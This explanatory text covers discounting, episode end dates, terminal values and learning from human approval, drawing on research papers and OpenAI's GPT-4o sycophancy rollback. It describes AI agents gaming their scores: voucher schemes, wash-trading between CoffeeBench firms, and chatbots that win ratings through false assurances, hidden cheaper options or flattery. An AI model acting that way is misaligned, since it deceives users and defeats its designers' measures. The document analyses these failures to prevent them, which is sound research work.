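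Costs can have the same effect as rewards. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (Tang, Teng and colleagues, 2014) studies agents that count today's cost in full and multiply all later costs by the same factor, $\beta$. Its main example is the economist George Akerlof's story of a person who keeps putting off posting a parcel. Suppose posting it takes 10 dollars' worth of effort, each day of delay costs 1 dollar, and $\beta$ is 0.8. Posting it tomorrow seems to cost $1 + 0.8 \times 10 = 9$ dollars, compared with 10 today, so the agent waits, and the next day it faces the same comparison. After ten days the delay alone has cost 10 dollars.

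The damage from waiting grows much faster if the cost of posting rises by 20 percent a day. Tomorrow's cost then seems to the agent to be $1.2 \times 0.8 = 0.96$ of today's, so it still waits. After ten days the job costs more than six times as much as it did at the start. Tang and colleagues prove that repeated postponement of this kind is the worst case for such agents, as Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren had conjectured.

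### Foreseeing the change of mind

Skalse and Abate compare three policies for an agent with inconsistent preferences, using a small example in which a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $1/(1+t)$. The agent can buy a gym membership, which loses it 1 point. It can then exercise, which loses it 16 points, and gain 30 points one step later from the benefits. At any point before exercising, it can go home for 0 points. At the start, the full plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, so it beats going home. Once the agent is at the gym, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home is better.

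A *precommitted* agent (Skalse and Abate call it resolute) keeps the preferences it had at the start, so it buys the membership and exercises. A *naive* agent makes the best plan at each step without expecting to abandon it, so it buys the membership and then goes home, for a value of −1. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it would go home, so it doesn't buy the membership. It avoids losing 1 point but misses the benefits of exercise. With exponential discounting, all three policies are the same.

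A sophisticated agent has a reason to bind itself. If the contract charged members more than 1 point for leaving without exercising, the agent would exercise once it was there, so buying the membership would be worthwhile. At the start, it would pay up to 1 extra point for such a clause. Taking options away can also help, but Tang and colleagues prove that finding a set of options whose removal gets the agent to its goal is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for all large problems. Finding the smallest total of intermediate rewards that would keep the agent going is also NP-hard.

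To define sophisticated behaviour in general, Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game. They look for an equilibrium, a policy from which no player gains by deviating alone. Under mild assumptions, at least one equilibrium always exists, but there can be several. For the offer that grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4, there are exactly two. The agent accepts either at every odd step, which gets it 1/2, or at every even step, which gets it 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter see this ambiguity as another reason to use consistent weights from the outset.

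Foresight can still help. *Here, there and everywhere* (2026) analyzes a control problem in which a naive agent keeps resetting its target to wherever the system happens to be. The sophisticated policy, which anticipates these resets, has a lower expected cost whenever the example's penalty is positive, and its advantage grows with the penalty. However, the inconsistency in this example comes from the moving target, not from a discount curve.

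Precommitment is difficult for people but can be easy for software, because the designer can store the starting date and keep using the original weights. The stored date has to carry over when the agent restarts. If the shop restarts its agent every morning and the count begins again at zero, the agent becomes naive again.

The distinction also matters when a system tries to infer what people want from what they do. Somebody who leaves the gym early may dislike exercise, or may have planned to stay longer and not kept to the plan. Skalse and Abate prove that if the person doesn't discount exponentially, even unlimited observations of their behaviour generally fit several reward functions, and an agent that does discount exponentially would act differently depending on which one it optimised. A system that picks the wrong one could learn to encourage the person's lapses instead of helping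 them do what they intended.

### Learning with other curves

Standard learning algorithms rely on an exponential curve, because they compute the value of a state as the next reward plus gamma times the value of the state after it. A hyperbolic curve has no single gamma to put there. Fedus and colleagues got around this with an identity:

$$\int_0^1 \gamma^t \, d\gamma = \frac{1}{1+t}$$

A hyperbolic weight is the average of the exponential weights for all gammas between 0 and 1. Fedus and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate values for several gammas at once, then combined them into approximately hyperbolic values for the agent to act on. This agent beat Rainbow, a strong standard agent, on 14 of 19 Atari video games. But another agent that learned values for the same gammas and acted on exponential values did about as well. The improvement seems to have come from learning about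 several horizons at once, not from acting on hyperbolic values.

Schultheis and colleagues objected that the resulting policy depends on the agent's situation but not on how much time has passed. With a non-exponential curve that starts at a fixed date, the best action can depend on both. Moghimi and colleagues add that an agent whose curve restarts at every step, like the naive agent in the gym example, may not be optimal for any single objective.

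Their own method keeps the average over gammas but changes the mix as time passes. After $t$ steps, they multiply each gamma's share by $\gamma^t$ and rescale the shares to add up to 1, so the shares of low gammas shrink quickly. After ten steps, the ratio of the share of 0.5 to the share of 0.99 is about a thousandth of what it was at the start. The agent therefore keeps judging its actions by the curve it had at the start, which is precommitment.

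This agent scored higher than the version with a restarting curve in 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 18 percent. Some of that gain came from telling the network how much time had passed. When the older version also received the time, the new one still scored higher in 33 games, with a median improvement of 8 percent. These results come from three training runs per game and a fifth of the usual amount of training. They also measure game scores, not whether an agent kept to its plans. The mix puts more weight on distant rewards as a game goes on, so part of the gain may come from that added patience. The new agent beat an exponential agent that acted on the highest gamma in the mix in 36 games, but that agent didn't receive the time, so the comparison doesn't settle whether patience contributed.

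Moghimi and colleagues also simulated an investor with an early goal and a late goal worth twice as much. Over 30 periods, the hyperbolic agent achieved the early goal in 44 percent of runs and the late one in 59 percent. An exponential agent with a gamma of 0.99 achieved the early goal in 28 percent and the late one in 70 percent. Moghimi and colleagues present this as a preference reversal, although it compares two agents with different plans rather than showing one agent abandon its plan.

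Methods for learning sophisticated policies are less developed. *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026) studies how to compute an equilibrium between an agent's current and future selves. According to *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026), progress on learning such equilibria by trial and error in continuous time has been very limited.

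### Two owners

An agent can have inconsistent preferences even if everyone it works for discounts exponentially. Suppose the shop has two owners, one with a daily gamma of 0.4 and one with 0.9, and the agent averages their discount weights. The rebate is again 10 dollars on day 10 or 15 dollars on day 11. The impatient owner always prefers the 10 dollars, because 0.4 is below 2/3, and the patient owner always prefers the 15.

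On day 0, the agent values the 10 dollars at 1.74 and the 15 dollars at 2.35, so it plans to wait. On day 10, the 10 dollars are worth 10 and the 15 dollars are worth $15 \times (0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 9.75$, so it takes the 10 dollars, even though neither owner's preferences have changed. On day 0, the impatient owner's weight for day 10 is only about 0.0001, so the plan reflects almost only the patient owner's preference. When day 10 arrives, both owners' weights for that day are 1. Fedus and colleagues use an identity by which a hyperbolic agent behaves like a committee with one member for every gamma between 0 and 1.

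Suppose people share the same outcomes but discount them at different rates. The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved that any rule for combining their preferences, not just averaging, must either follow one person's discount rate or be time-inconsistent, provided the rule respects unanimous wishes and works the same way on every date.

A compromise gamma doesn't solve this. An agent with a gamma of 0.65, halfway between the owners' gammas, is consistent but can accept a deal that both owners would refuse. For example, a deal that costs 4 dollars today, brings in 13 tomorrow and costs 10 the day after has a value of $-4 + 13\gamma - 10\gamma^2$, which is −0.4 for each owner and about +0.2 for the agent.

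The agent can also precommit to the weights the owners had on day 0. It then waits for the 15 dollars as planned, but on day 10 it has to give the patient owner about 3,300 times as much weight as the impatient one. The impatient owner could reasonably object that this is no longer equal treatment. The agent also has to remember when the plan began, because its current situation alone doesn't determine the right weights. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) makes this a general requirement. A non-Markovian reward depends on the history, not just on the present state and action. If another owner with a gamma of 0.4 joins on day 5, the designer has to decide when her discount curve begins. Starting it on day 5 instead of day 0 gives her almost 100 times as much weight on day 10.

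## When should the counting stop, and what is worth something at the end?

A fixed end date keeps an agent's plans consistent, but results after that date add nothing to its score. Suppose the shop scores its complaints agent on total profit up to 31 December, with no discount. A refund still costs 20 dollars and keeps a customer who brings in 1 dollar each day afterwards. With $n$ days left in the year, paying adds $n - 20$ dollars to the score. The agent therefore pays through 10 December, breaks even on 11 December and refuses every refund from 12 December on. The end date causes these refusals rather than impatience, since a dollar on 31 December counts as much as a dollar today.

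If complaints arrive evenly over the year, the agent refuses 5 to 6 percent of them. The share rises to 22 percent if the shop scores the agent every 90 days and to two thirds if it does so every 30 days. If the scoring period is three weeks or less, the agent never has a reason to pay. Larger investments stop being worthwhile earlier. For example, a repair that costs 100 dollars and saves 1 dollar a day stops being worthwhile 100 days before the end of the period.

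### Crediting what the agent leaves behind

The usual fix is a *terminal value*, which the designer assigns to what the agent leaves behind at the end of an episode. If the shop adds $V$ dollars for every customer it still has on 31 December, paying a refund adds $n - 20 + V$ dollars. A $V$ of 5 limits the refusals to the last 15 days, and any $V$ above 20 eliminates them.

The right number depends on what happens after the end date. Suppose again that each customer has a 1 percent chance per day of moving away. A customer who is still there on 31 December will then bring in 99 dollars on average afterwards. With $V = 99$, the expected gain from paying is

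$$-20 + 99\,(1 - 0.99^n) + 0.99^n \times 99 = 79.$$

The middle term is the expected profit from the customer before the end of the year, and the last term is the chance that he is still a customer then, multiplied by the terminal value. This terminal value is the only one that makes the $n$ cancel out exactly, so that the agent makes the same choice every day of the year as it would if the counting never stopped.

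Someone has to know the 99-dollar value, though, and decide what counts as a customer. If the shop credits 99 dollars for every open account, the agent can give 25-dollar vouchers on 31 December to people who open an account and never come back. Each voucher raises the score by 74 dollars and costs the shop 25. The agent could also make accounts impossible to close until January. Both are *reward hacking*, which means scoring well through behaviour the designer did not want. A terminal value is particularly vulnerable to it because the agent only has to make the books look good on one day.

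### Three ways to close the books

Designers of simulated businesses for language models have answered this question in different ways. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model 500 dollars and a vending machine that costs 2 dollars a day. The score is the bank balance after a simulated year, and the instructions explicitly exclude unrealised profits. Stock in storage, a reliable supplier and satisfied customers are all worth nothing at the end. The model also has to collect cash from the machine by hand, so any cash still inside on the last night presumably doesn't count either. Customers can demand refunds at any time, and a refund on the last day can only lower the score.

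Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, put one agent in charge of 20 machines and a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days, with 40,000 yuan to start. They score it on net assets:

$$NA_T = B_T + \sum_k c_k h_{k,T}$$

Here $B_T$ is the cash at the end, $h_{k,T}$ is the number of unexpired units of product $k$ on shelves, in the warehouse or in transit, and $c_k$ is what one unit cost. Buying stock leaves the score unchanged at first, because it turns cash into goods with the same recorded value. The agent therefore has much less reason to run down its stock before the end. But a snack that expires tomorrow counts for as much as a fresh one, and a product nobody wants counts for as much as a bestseller with the same cost. The formula also leaves out customer loyalty, though this matters less than in a real business, because Shi and colleagues' demand model has no term for how well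 a machine served its customers in the past.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) uses accounts closer to those of a real firm. Six agents run two farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 simulated days, and each agent's score is its firm's net income. A sale counts as revenue on delivery, even if the buyer has 90 days to pay. A firm counts the cost of stock only when it sells that stock. When the run ends, the simulator writes remaining stock down to its cost or its recent market price, whichever is lower, and writes down debts owed by firms that can't pay them.

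The market price is the median over the last 14 days, with a ceiling for each product. It excludes trades between firms that also sold to each other in the opposite direction. These rules close a loophole that some agents found when Sugiura and colleagues removed the revaluation. Two firms could each buy a kilogram of green coffee for 7 dollars and sell it to the other for 12,000 dollars. Each would book a profit of 11,993 dollars and own a kilogram recorded at 12,000. The ceiling for green coffee is 22.50 dollars, so revaluing the kilogram takes back at least 11,977.50 dollars of that profit.

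The *CoffeeBench* rules still give no credit for some lasting assets. A roaster can buy extra capacity once for 2,500 dollars, and the simulator deducts the full price immediately. The purchase has to earn that back before day 90, however long the equipment would last. A retailer that keeps a product in stock gradually gains up to 5 kilograms a day of regular demand, but that demand is worth nothing at closing.

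Suppose a firm holds stock on the last evening that cost it 100 dollars. The three rules would credit it with these amounts:

| What the rule counts | Market price 60 dollars | Market price 150 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Bank balance only | 0 | 0 |
| Cash plus stock at cost | 100 | 100 |
| Accounts with revaluation | 60 | 100 |

Each amount is also the lowest price the agent would accept just before closing. An agent scored on its bank balance gains by selling at any price. If its score counts unsold stock at cost, it would turn down 90 dollars for goods that cost more than that, even if their market price is 60.

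A bank balance is hard to inflate and easy to check, while the wider measures need somebody to set prices and block manipulation. The last few weeks of a simulated year probably do little to distort a ranking of models, since every model faces the same rule. An owner who plans to reopen on 1 January has more reason to worry about those weeks.

### Time limits in training

Designers often cut an episode short for reasons unrelated to the task, such as restarting the agent elsewhere to vary its experience. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes these cut-offs from time limits that are part of the task, because learning algorithms need to treat the two differently.

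If the time limit is part of the task, the agent's input has to include how much time is left. In a simple example, an agent can stay where it is for 0 points or jump into a trap. The jump earns 1 point, and every later step in the trap loses 1. With ten steps in total, an agent that is given the time left does best by staying for nine steps and jumping on the tenth. Without that input, the agent can't tell the tenth step from the others, so its best option is never to jump.

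A clock also lets an agent time its risks. In another example, a car is stuck in a queue before an exit. Waiting has a 50 percent chance of moving it forward one place. Overtaking has an 80 percent chance, but also a 10 percent chance of a collision. When the car is one place from the exit with a single step left, overtaking is clearly better. With two steps left, and if the car stays put in the remaining 10 percent of overtaking attempts, waiting first and then overtaking if needed gives a 90 percent chance of getting out, while overtaking first gives 88 percent.

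With a yearly score, hiding the calendar from the shop agent would stop its December refusals. The agent would need one rule for all dates, and since complaints arrive on average 182 days before the end, the best rule is to pay. In 30-day episodes, however, the average is 14.5 days, so the same agent would refuse every refund, even on the first of the month. Hiding the calendar only spreads the effect of the end date over all dates. A language-model agent can often read the date in its e-mails anyway.

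Pardo and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on 19 simulated control tasks, with and without the remaining time as an input. Including the time improved results on many of the tasks, most clearly when future rewards were not discounted, where the version without it often failed badly. In one task, a simulated one-legged hopping robot had 300 time steps to get as far as it could. When it was given the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gained distance within the time limit, but the robot would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

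When the limit belongs only to training, the common mistake is to treat the cut-off as a real ending. After a real ending there is no further reward, so the value of the next state is zero. If the program also enters zero at a training cut-off, the algorithm learns that a robot in full stride has no future. The correction, called partial-episode bootstrapping, uses the following target, where $r$ is the reward and $\hat v(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state:

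$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at real endings} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including cut-offs} \end{cases}$$

The estimate $\hat v(s')$ serves the same purpose as the 99 dollars per customer, except that the agent learns it from experience. With this correction, the hopping robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps but could hop for at least a million. In a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20, episodes lasted three steps. The standard agent headed for the nearest goal, while the corrected agent always headed for the 50-point goal.

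The correction is only as accurate as the estimate it uses. If every episode starts in the same place and ends early, the agent never reaches the later states whose values it needs to estimate. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend varying the starting points. Similarly, a shop agent trained only on customers' first month would have no basis for estimating what they are worth after a year.

### When there is no last date

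Dropping both the end date and the discount leads to a different failure. Suppose the shop has a deposit that grows by 10 dollars a day until the agent cashes it in. Cashing it in brings 1,000 dollars on day 100 and 1,010 on day 101, so waiting one more day always brings more, but never cashing it in brings nothing. No policy is therefore best, even though the agent weights every date equally and its preferences are consistent.

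Discounting restores a best date, but that date depends on gamma rather than on the shop's needs. With a gamma of 0.99, days 99 and 100 are equally good. With 0.999, the best date is around day 1,000. The best date keeps moving later as gamma approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal. Such a policy is guaranteed to exist only when there are finitely many states, and this deposit can reach any size. Average reward doesn't give a best date either, because a single payment averages out to zero whenever it comes. If the deposit instead grows by 2 percent a day, even a gamma of 0.99 gives no best date, since each day of waiting multiplies the discounted value by $1.02 \times 0.99 = 1.0098$.

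Marcus Hutter, Lattimore's co-author on consistent discounting, faced this problem with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and maximises its expected reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the horizon as the model's only significant arbitrary choice. If the agent's lifetime is known, it can count rewards until the end of that lifetime. Usually it isn't known, because people decide how long to run an agent based on how well it does. Discounting introduces an arbitrary time scale, but a horizon that grows with the agent's age doesn't require fixing one in advance. Hutter suggests that people plan roughly like this, looking about as many years ahead as they have lived. He was still uncomfortable with limiting the agent's foresight in principle.

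An infinite horizon has no such limit, but it can produce the worst possible behaviour. In Hutter's example, an agent that works for $s$ days in a row can then take $s^2$ days of holiday. It earns 1 point for each day of holiday and nothing for work. An agent with 110 days to live does best to work for 10 days and rest for 100. Alternating 2 days of work with 4 of holiday would earn it only about 73 points. With 10,100 days, it should work for the first 100. The longer the lifetime, the later the holiday starts, so an agent with an infinite lifetime works forever and earns nothing. The earlier *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* notes that the finite version behaves as intended but the infinite one fails.

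Hutter left open whether any sufficiently large and simple number, such as $2^{2^{16}}$ steps, would be good enough or whether the horizon is a central problem for planning. Such a number would not work for the shop's deposit, because the agent would wait until the last of those steps.

### When ruin ends the count

An agent's own decisions can also end the count, for example by bankrupting the shop. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent with a budget $b$ that rises and falls with its rewards. The process stops when the budget reaches zero, and the agent can't lose more than it has. The value of action $a$ at step $t$ is then

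$$q_t(b,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(-b, R_a)\big] + \sum_{b'>0} P(b' \mid b,a)\, v_{t+1}(b').$$

The expectation is the immediate reward $R_a$ with losses cut off at $b$, which favours gambling. The sum is the value of continuing with a new budget $b'$, which favours caution because ruin forfeits all later reward. Any other ending, including a person switching the agent off, forfeits it too. As the end date approaches, the agent has less future reward to lose, so gambling becomes more attractive.

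In one of their examples, a player with 1 dollar chooses between two coins in each round. The silver coin always pays 1 dollar. The golden coin wins or loses 10 dollars with equal probability, so its expected value is 0 for a player who can cover the full loss. But a player with 1 dollar can lose only that dollar, so in the last round gold is worth $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 1 = 4.50$ dollars. With three rounds to go, starting with gold gives an expected final budget of 6.88 dollars, compared with 6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds, choosing silver every time guarantees 11 dollars, while starting with gold gives an expected budget of only about 10. The player maximises expected money in both cases, so the best first choice changes only because the number of rounds does.

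Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove three general results, all of them sufficient conditions. With a large enough budget, roughly the number of remaining steps times the largest possible gain or loss, the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward. With a very small budget close to the end, it picks the action with the largest possible gains, weighted by their probability, and ignores the losses. With a small budget and enough future at stake, it picks the action most likely to keep it going, provided that this action's advantage in survival is large enough. (The printed theorem for this case subtracts the rewards in the wrong order, but the proof uses the right one.)

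The theorem does not prove that a long horizon always makes a poor agent cautious, because it assumes that the agent can get out of danger quickly. If every action open to the agent carries a 10 percent risk of ruin, for example, the theorem doesn't cover small differences in safety, however long the horizon. The model also assumes a single resource, known probabilities and an agent that optimises perfectly.

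Larger fines don't deter an agent that is nearly broke. With $1 left, it loses the same dollar whether the fine is $10 or $10,000, and its owner may have to pay the rest. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding the outcomes of a safe alternative. This works if that alternative can't lead to the outcome the owner wants to avoid.

If a designer can keep tracking a firm's accounts after bankruptcy, a simpler option is to count unpaid debts as a negative terminal value. In the last round, gold is then worth 0 and silver 1, so the gamble is no longer worth taking. *CoffeeBench* instead ranks a bankrupt firm as not having finished, whatever it earned before. This also discourages a last-minute gamble, but a firm that cares only about its rank could become too cautious and turn down a very profitable deal because of a tiny risk of bankruptcy.

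## What do agents learn from immediate approval?

A terminal value works only if somebody knows what a customer will be worth after the episode ends. Developers who train language models on human approval mostly avoid this problem by asking people how good an answer looks right after they read it and using that rating as the reward.

### From ratings to reward

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. It starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and from examples of good answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. From thousands of such choices, the developers fit a second model, the *reward model*, which gives each answer a score $r$. They adjust the scores to predict the raters' choices as well as possible under this formula:

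$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. With a lead of 1 point, it predicts that 73 percent will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and with a lead of 3 points, 95 percent. In the final stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model drifts from its original version. A shortcut called DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' choices.

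When a rater scores an answer immediately, its later consequences affect the reward only through the rater's forecast of them, and the answer itself can change that forecast. Raising the discount factor, gamma, would not make the actual consequences affect the reward, because the rater scores the answer before they happen.

Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent whether a 60-dollar heater will warm his garage. It would be worth 100 dollars to him if it did, but the chance is only 20 percent, so buying it would lose him 40 dollars on average. If the agent assures him that it will work and his confidence rises to 90 percent, he expects to gain 30 dollars, so he buys the heater and gives the agent top marks. If the agent had answered honestly, he would have kept his money and gained nothing. The false assurance therefore seems 30 dollars better to him than the honest answer, although it leaves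 him 40 dollars worse off on average.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) define a conversation's *foresight value* as the result the customer expects, given what they believe after the conversation. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, collects the rating only after a simulation has shown what happens next.

### Rating after the purchase

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each task, the chatbot sees a table with the prices and eight features of three options. The customer doesn't see the features and has to ask. For example, one customer needs a television with 8K resolution and would like the cheapest one that has it. His *true utility* is −1 if he buys a set without 8K and 0 if he buys nothing. If he buys a set with 8K, it is the lowest price of any 8K set divided by the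 price he paid. If the 8K sets are priced at 1,438 and 1,860 dollars, buying the cheaper one gives him a utility of 1, and buying the more expensive one gives him 0.77.

A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy and chose the store with the better service. For immediate feedback, it chose right after the conversations. For "partial hindsight", it first received a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it had bought really had 8K. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons per task for training and used them to train two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. For Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, the results were as follows, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1:

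| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. They still rated their satisfaction at about 4.9 on the original five-point scale. Satisfaction rose during training while utility fell, so stopping earlier would have limited the harm and training longer would have increased it. Hindsight raised utility to 0.18, but that is a modest improvement on the 0 a customer gets by buying nothing.

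The effects partly carried over to other tasks. Liang and colleagues trained models only on shopping, then tested whether they made up facts. Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback.

They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, on 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a product requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

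| Average result | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants' first ratings of the two chatbots hardly differ, so a company that collected only those ratings would have no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a participant's first rating and true utility.

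The participants were spending imaginary money on requirements that somebody else had chosen, and most finished in about five minutes. The training data also came from a simulated customer. Liang and colleagues checked this simulation by comparing the simulated customer's preferred store with the majority choice of 30 people in each of 10 scenarios. The choices matched in all ten, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true match rate of about 75 percent.

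### What a simulation leaves out

Hindsight simulation helps even when the simulator is not very accurate. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes of its own advice, true utility under PPO was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator. This is because the chatbot's claims can change what the customer buys but not the simulator's output about the product. For example, an assurance about the heater doesn't make the simulated garage any warmer. The developers have to keep the conversation out of the simulator's input, since the chatbot's claims might otherwise affect the simulated outcome too.

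A mistaken simulator still causes harm, because the chatbot learns to give advice that works in the simulation, even if it fails in reality. Liang and colleagues worked with an easy case, in which the outcome follows from a product table, but no such table exists for how a career change affects a marriage. They acknowledge that a simple query may not capture processes with many stages.

The simulation also has to stop somewhere. For rewards that vary by at most $\Delta$ per step, Liang and colleagues bound the difference in return that $N$ steps of hindsight can miss at

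$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a daily gamma of 0.99 and a customer who brings in at most 1 dollar a day, even a perfect 30-day simulation can miss up to 73 dollars of the customer's discounted value.

An agent can also exploit whatever the rater doesn't find out. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot had information on one for 950 dollars and another for 770. After training with partial hindsight, it mentioned only the first, and the customer bought it. The simulated outcome would have shown that the machine had adjustable racks, but not that a cheaper one existed, so the omission would not have lowered the chatbot's rating. Liang and colleagues also tried "oracle hindsight", which gives the rater the full information, but outside a simulation, customers rarely learn what they would have got from the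 options they turned down.

### When progress becomes the goal

The heater customer's forecast was wrong, but *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that raters can cause trouble even when their forecasts are right. People approve of some things for their own sake and of others for what they lead to. An assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream can't tell from that choice whether she likes the taste, or dislikes it but cares about her health. If training treats the vegetables as valuable in themselves, the assistant may pursue them even when they don't improve her health.

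Their main example has three states, and a repair service makes it concrete. While the agent waits for work, it earns nothing, and at each step there is a 1 percent chance that a broken heater comes in. Examining the heater costs 1 point per step. From there the agent can either keep examining it or finish the job, which earns 100 points and sends the agent back to waiting. (The general example uses letters for the 1 percent and the 100 points.)

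An agent that finishes every job goes through cycles of 102 steps on average, with 100 spent waiting, one examining and one at the finished job. It earns 99 points per cycle, or 0.97 per step. An agent that examines the same heater forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

Suppose the raters see an examination as a good sign and the learned reward gives it 5 points instead of −1. Examining forever then earns 5 points per step, while finishing jobs earns 105 points every 102 steps, or 1.03 per step. The best policy under the learned reward is therefore the worst one under the true reward. Any reward above 0.99 points per examination has the same effect.

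Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as a mixture of the true reward $r$ and the value $V_*$ of being in a state, which includes the rewards that follow:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta V_*$$

A $\beta$ of 0 gives the true reward, and a $\beta$ of 1 treats value as if it were reward. Adding a constant to the learned reward or multiplying it by a positive number changes nothing. In this example, the value of examining the heater is about 97 points higher than that of waiting, because 100 points are one step away. The agent gets stuck once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.02, so a learned reward that is 98 percent correct can still produce the worst policy. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this kind of example, any $\beta$ above 0, however small, makes the agent get stuck if the final reward is large enough and the chances to earn it are rare enough.

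Ordinary reward learning can produce this mixture. The standard method assumes that a rater comparing two short clips of behaviour adds up the rewards inside each clip. A sensible rater also considers where each clip ends, and prefers the one that leaves the agent next to an open heater with the right tools. Marklund and colleagues prove that if raters compare single steps from the same starting state this way, the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant, which is the extreme case where $\beta$ is 1.

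The error comes from rewarding the same forecast again at every step, so raters with better foresight would not fix it. If an episode consists of one answer and one rating, the agent is rewarded for the forecast only once. The danger grows when developers apply the same kind of reward to agents that take hundreds of steps.

Something similar has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask these patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. An AI that learned its reward from therapists' choices between transcripts could get credit for every minute of resistance. A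 cured patient would leave and provide no more reward, so the AI would get the most reward by continuing to ask patients to resist for only one minute at a time.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of the mixture to be too strict for real settings. They offer two warning signs: a large reward that the agent can't collect often, and a promising but unrewarding state that it can return to at will. Rewarding each action by how it compares with the best available action might fix the problem. Finishing the job would then earn 0 and examining the heater again about −2, so the agent would gain nothing by lingering. In theory this keeps the best policy unchanged, but in experiments by W. Bradley Knox and colleagues, agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated that comparison.

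### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

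The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with and without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily.

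The tests before the launch missed the same problem as the training. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the formal launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model.

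The problem became obvious within three days because the flattery was visible in the answers. A few days of monitoring might not reveal a habit that slowly weakens users' skills.

### Flattery and advice in experiments

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, across 11 language models, AI affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. Their article in *Science* also reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. A preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed results for two of the experiments, with 1,604 participants.

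In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict in which users of the website Reddit had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read an AI response that either sided with the narrator or agreed with Reddit, and answered questions as if they were the narrator. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to affirm the participant's actions or not to. The differences on scales from 1 to 7 were:

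| Sycophantic minus non-sycophantic AI | Written conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for people's own conflicts, which is the more realistic setting. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the answers that made people less willing to apologise.

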